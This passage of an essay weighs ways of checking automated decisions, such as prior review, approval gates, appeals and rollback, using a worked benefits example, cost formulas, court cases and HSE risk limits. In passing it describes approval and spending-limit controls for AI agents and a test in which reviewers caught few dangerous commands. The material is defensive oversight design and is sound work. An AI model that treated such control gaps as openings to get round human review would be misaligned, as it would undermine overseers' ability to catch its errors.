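3. *Will anyone notice an error?* A customer will spot a double charge on her card. A job applicant whose CV a program misread only sees a rejection, so the employer has to look for such errors itself.
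4. *What does a week of error cost?* The answer should include the affected person's losses, and whether they grow. One week without benefit may mean a late bill, and eight weeks an eviction.

Ghanem uses similar criteria for security software and also considers whether an attacker could manipulate the system's inputs. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". But reversibility helps only if someone notices the error while restoration is still possible.

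| Answers | Main mechanism | Usually combined with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect, hard to restore | Limits set in advance and an automatic stop | A kill function; compensation | Share trading |
| Effect can wait, impossible to restore, costly | Approval gate | Backups beyond the program's reach | Deleting a customer database |
| Effect can wait, errors often go unnoticed, harm grows | Review before the effect | Appeals; random samples | Stopping a benefit |
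| Waiting itself does harm | Provisional approval during the review | Recovering the money if the refusal was right | Refusing an urgent drug |
| Easy to restore, someone soon notices, cheap | Letting the decision run, then rollback | Version history | An agent editing project files |
| Easy to repay, nobody notices, cheap per person | Random samples | Correction in bulk | Overcharging phone customers by a few cents |

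Most of these combinations pair an early mechanism with a late one, because the early one will miss some errors. Bhadane and colleagues also vary the response with the kind of doubt. If the evidence for an action looks weak, their controller may let the action go ahead under observation when it is reversible, but otherwise sends it to a person.

### What checking and correcting cost

Correcting automated decisions afterwards is usually much cheaper than checking them beforehand, because the cost depends on the number of errors people find rather than the total number of decisions. But errors that nobody finds continue to do harm, and where that harm accumulates, it can outweigh all the other costs combined.

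*total cost = checks and appeals + harm before correction + harm from errors nobody corrects*

In an invented example, a program stops 100,000 benefit payments a year, 2,000 of them wrongly. Each wrong stop costs the claimant €100 a week for 52 weeks, or €5,200, unless someone corrects it. The office can review every stop before it takes effect, at €8 each, or hold and review only the riskiest 10%, which contain 60% of the errors. In both cases, reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see. The office can also rely on appeals, which cost €150 each. Of the 2,000 wronged people, 200 appeal, and 160 succeed after ten weeks.

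| | Review everything | Review the riskiest 10% | Appeals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks or appeals | 100,000 × €8 = €800,000 | 10,000 × €8 = €80,000 | 200 × €150 = €30,000 |
| Errors corrected | 2,000 × 70% = 1,400 | 1,200 × 70% = 840 | 160 |
| Harm before correction | €0 | €0 | 160 × 10 × €100 = €160,000 |
| Errors left | 600 | 1,160 | 1,840 |
| Harm from those | 600 × €5,200 = €3,120,000 | 1,160 × €5,200 = €6,032,000 | 1,840 × €5,200 = €9,568,000 |
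| **Total** | **€3,920,000** | **€6,112,000** | **€9,758,000** |

Reviewing every decision is by far the cheapest option overall. Relying on appeals costs the office only €30,000, but it costs claimants €9.7 million.

Now suppose a wrong stop costs the claimant only €1 a week, or €52 a year:

- *Review everything*: €800,000 + 600 × €52 = €831,200
- *Review the riskiest 10%*: €80,000 + 1,160 × €52 = €140,320
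- *Appeals only*: €30,000 + 160 × €10 + 1,840 × €52 = €127,280

The order is reversed because of what it costs to catch one error. In the riskiest tenth, the office spends €80,000 to catch 840 errors, about €95 each. In the other 90,000 cases, it would spend €720,000 to catch 560 more, about €1,286 each. Reviewing either group is worth the money when an error costs €5,200, but not when it costs €52. On these figures, a wrong stop must cost the claimant more than about €25 a week for reviewing everything to be cheaper than reviewing just the riskiest tenth.

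The office could combine review of every decision with appeals. If the 600 people the review missed appeal and succeed at the same rates, 60 will appeal and 48 will win. That adds €9,000 in costs and prevents €201,600 of harm, so the total falls to about €3.73 million.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), on software that reads documents such as invoices and payslips, gives a general rule for when review is worthwhile. Rearranged slightly, it is:

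*chance of error without review − chance of error after review > cost of a review ÷ cost of an error*

In the benefits example, review lowers the chance of a wrongful stop by 1.4 percentage points, from 2% to 0.6%. The right-hand side is €8 ÷ €5,200, or about 0.15%, in the first version and €8 ÷ €52, or about 15%, in the second. An organisation that uses one confidence threshold for all its decisions will therefore review too many decisions where a mistake costs little, or too few where it costs a lot.

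*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found the same pattern in a test of an environmental AI system that refers doubtful cases to people. Referring those cases cost slightly more than full automation when a missed case cost 5 units, but 19% less when a miss cost 10 units and 78% less when it cost 100.

### How realistic the example is

The example's appeal figures are close to those KFF reported for Medicare Advantage. The assumption about risky cases is also plausible. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that reviewing the 5% of hiring decisions that a bias test ranked worst found 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing a random selection found 6%. That test looked for one kind of error, so a benefits office that has to look for many kinds might do worse.

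The 70% catch rate is probably optimistic. If reviewers caught only 14% of errors, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, reviewing everything would cost €9.74 million, almost the same as relying on appeals.

Telling reviewers where to look may save more than ranking the files. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on food benefits in the United States. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. In the simulation, reviewers guided by a risk score spend ten minutes searching each whole part of a case, such as earnings, and have a 50% chance of correcting any errors in it. Reviewers guided by an AI system spend five minutes on each flagged discrepancy and correct 80% of the real errors among them.

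Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, combining flags with risk scores brought 26 below the limit. Risk scores alone brought 25 below it, at a median of about seven times the review cost. Much of this advantage comes from the assumed times and catch rates, though the combination still had a lower review cost in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied them. The flags were simulated, and no AI system read real case files. Such a system would also miss a job the applicant never mentioned.

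### What the totals leave out

*Correct decisions that reviewers reverse.* If reviewers wrongly cancel 1% of the 98,000 correct stops, 980 people keep a benefit they are not entitled to. At €100 a week for a year, the office overpays €5.1 million. Counting this as a full loss raises the cost of reviewing everything to about €9.0 million. If the office reviews only the riskiest tenth, the same error rate affects 88 people and the total is about €6.6 million, so this becomes the cheapest option. The ranking changes once the office counts each overpaid euro as a loss of more than about 47 cents, so it can change even if the office reasonably thinks it worse to withhold a euro wrongly than to overpay one.

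Reviewers who make too many mistakes can lower overall accuracy. In the environmental study, simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered it from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

*Delay for everyone.* If the office holds all stops for a week, it pays €9.8 million more to the 98,000 people whose benefit should end. If the program granted benefits instead, a week's hold would make everyone entitled to money wait for it. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a related delay, in which time spent on one case holds up every case behind it. In that model, review is worthwhile only above a certain level of risk, so a busy office should let more low-risk cases through without review than a quiet one.

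If 1,000 people whose benefits were correctly stopped also appeal, their unfounded appeals add €150,000 to the cost. This hardly matters when a wrong stop costs €100 a week. When a wrong stop costs €1 a week, it more than doubles the cost of the appeals option and makes that option more expensive than reviewing the riskiest tenth.

A claimant may suffer harms that money does not measure, such as months of fear that she will lose her flat or the feeling that nobody listened. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites research in which people valued a procedure largely for the say it gave them. An office that counts only corrected errors will therefore undervalue appeals. Chohlas-Wood did not measure slower approvals, extra paperwork or wrongful denials, though a state under pressure to cut its error rate could easily cause more of all three.

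### Limits that come before the comparison

One objection to this method is that it lets an organisation buy the right to harm a few people. The example partly supports this objection, because when a wrong stop costs €1 a week, offering no remedy costs €104,000, less than any of the three options. The method also adds up losses across people, so small savings for many taxpayers can outweigh the ruin of one family.

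US constitutional law relies on a comparison of this kind, set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A man whose disability benefits had been stopped argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of error and the likely value of a hearing, and the cost to the government. It held that written procedures were enough before the benefits stopped, partly because anyone who later won would receive back pay. But getting a decision after a hearing took more than a year, and back pay would not undo the hardship suffered in the meantime. Justice Brennan's dissent noted that the family had reportedly lost their house and furniture, and that the parents and children had to sleep in one bed.

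In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw criticised the Court for concentrating on technique at the expense of values. But the Court argued that cost matters because money spent on hearings may come out of the benefits of people who deserve them. It also left in place an earlier ruling that welfare recipients must get a hearing *before* their payments stop, because they may have nothing else to live on.

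That earlier ruling suggests a better reply to the objection, which is to set fixed limits on irreversible harm first and then compare costs only among the options within those limits. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), does something similar. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as generally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below those limits, HSE compares costs with benefits but can give extra weight to safety. HSE's reason for setting limits is that a cost comparison alone puts no upper bound on risk.

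The benefits office could rule that nobody loses the money they need for rent or food until a person has read their file and heard their side. If this applies to 5,000 of the 100,000 stops, reviewing them costs €40,000 at €8 each, or €400,000 if hearing from people makes each review ten times as expensive. The office would review these 5,000 even if the comparison favours appeals, and would use the comparison for the other 95,000.

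Software can apply the same order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval system for agents that first blocks forbidden actions, then approves low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that also limits spending on each task, because a purchasing agent might place 40 bad orders that are each small enough to be approved.

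A limit expressed as an error rate needs testing, and a short run without errors proves little. If the office allows one wrong stop per 1,000 among the stops it has reviewed, it needs a random sample of about 3,000 with no errors to be 95% confident of meeting the limit:

*sample needed = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995*

HSE acknowledges that fixed limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend out of proportion to the benefit. A limit of zero wrong stops would force the office either to stop using the program or to keep paying everyone. Strict limits are more workable if reserved for the worst harms, such as losing a home or going without essential treatment. The office should also set them before it sees the program's results, since managers who already know the error rate will be tempted to choose a limit just above it.
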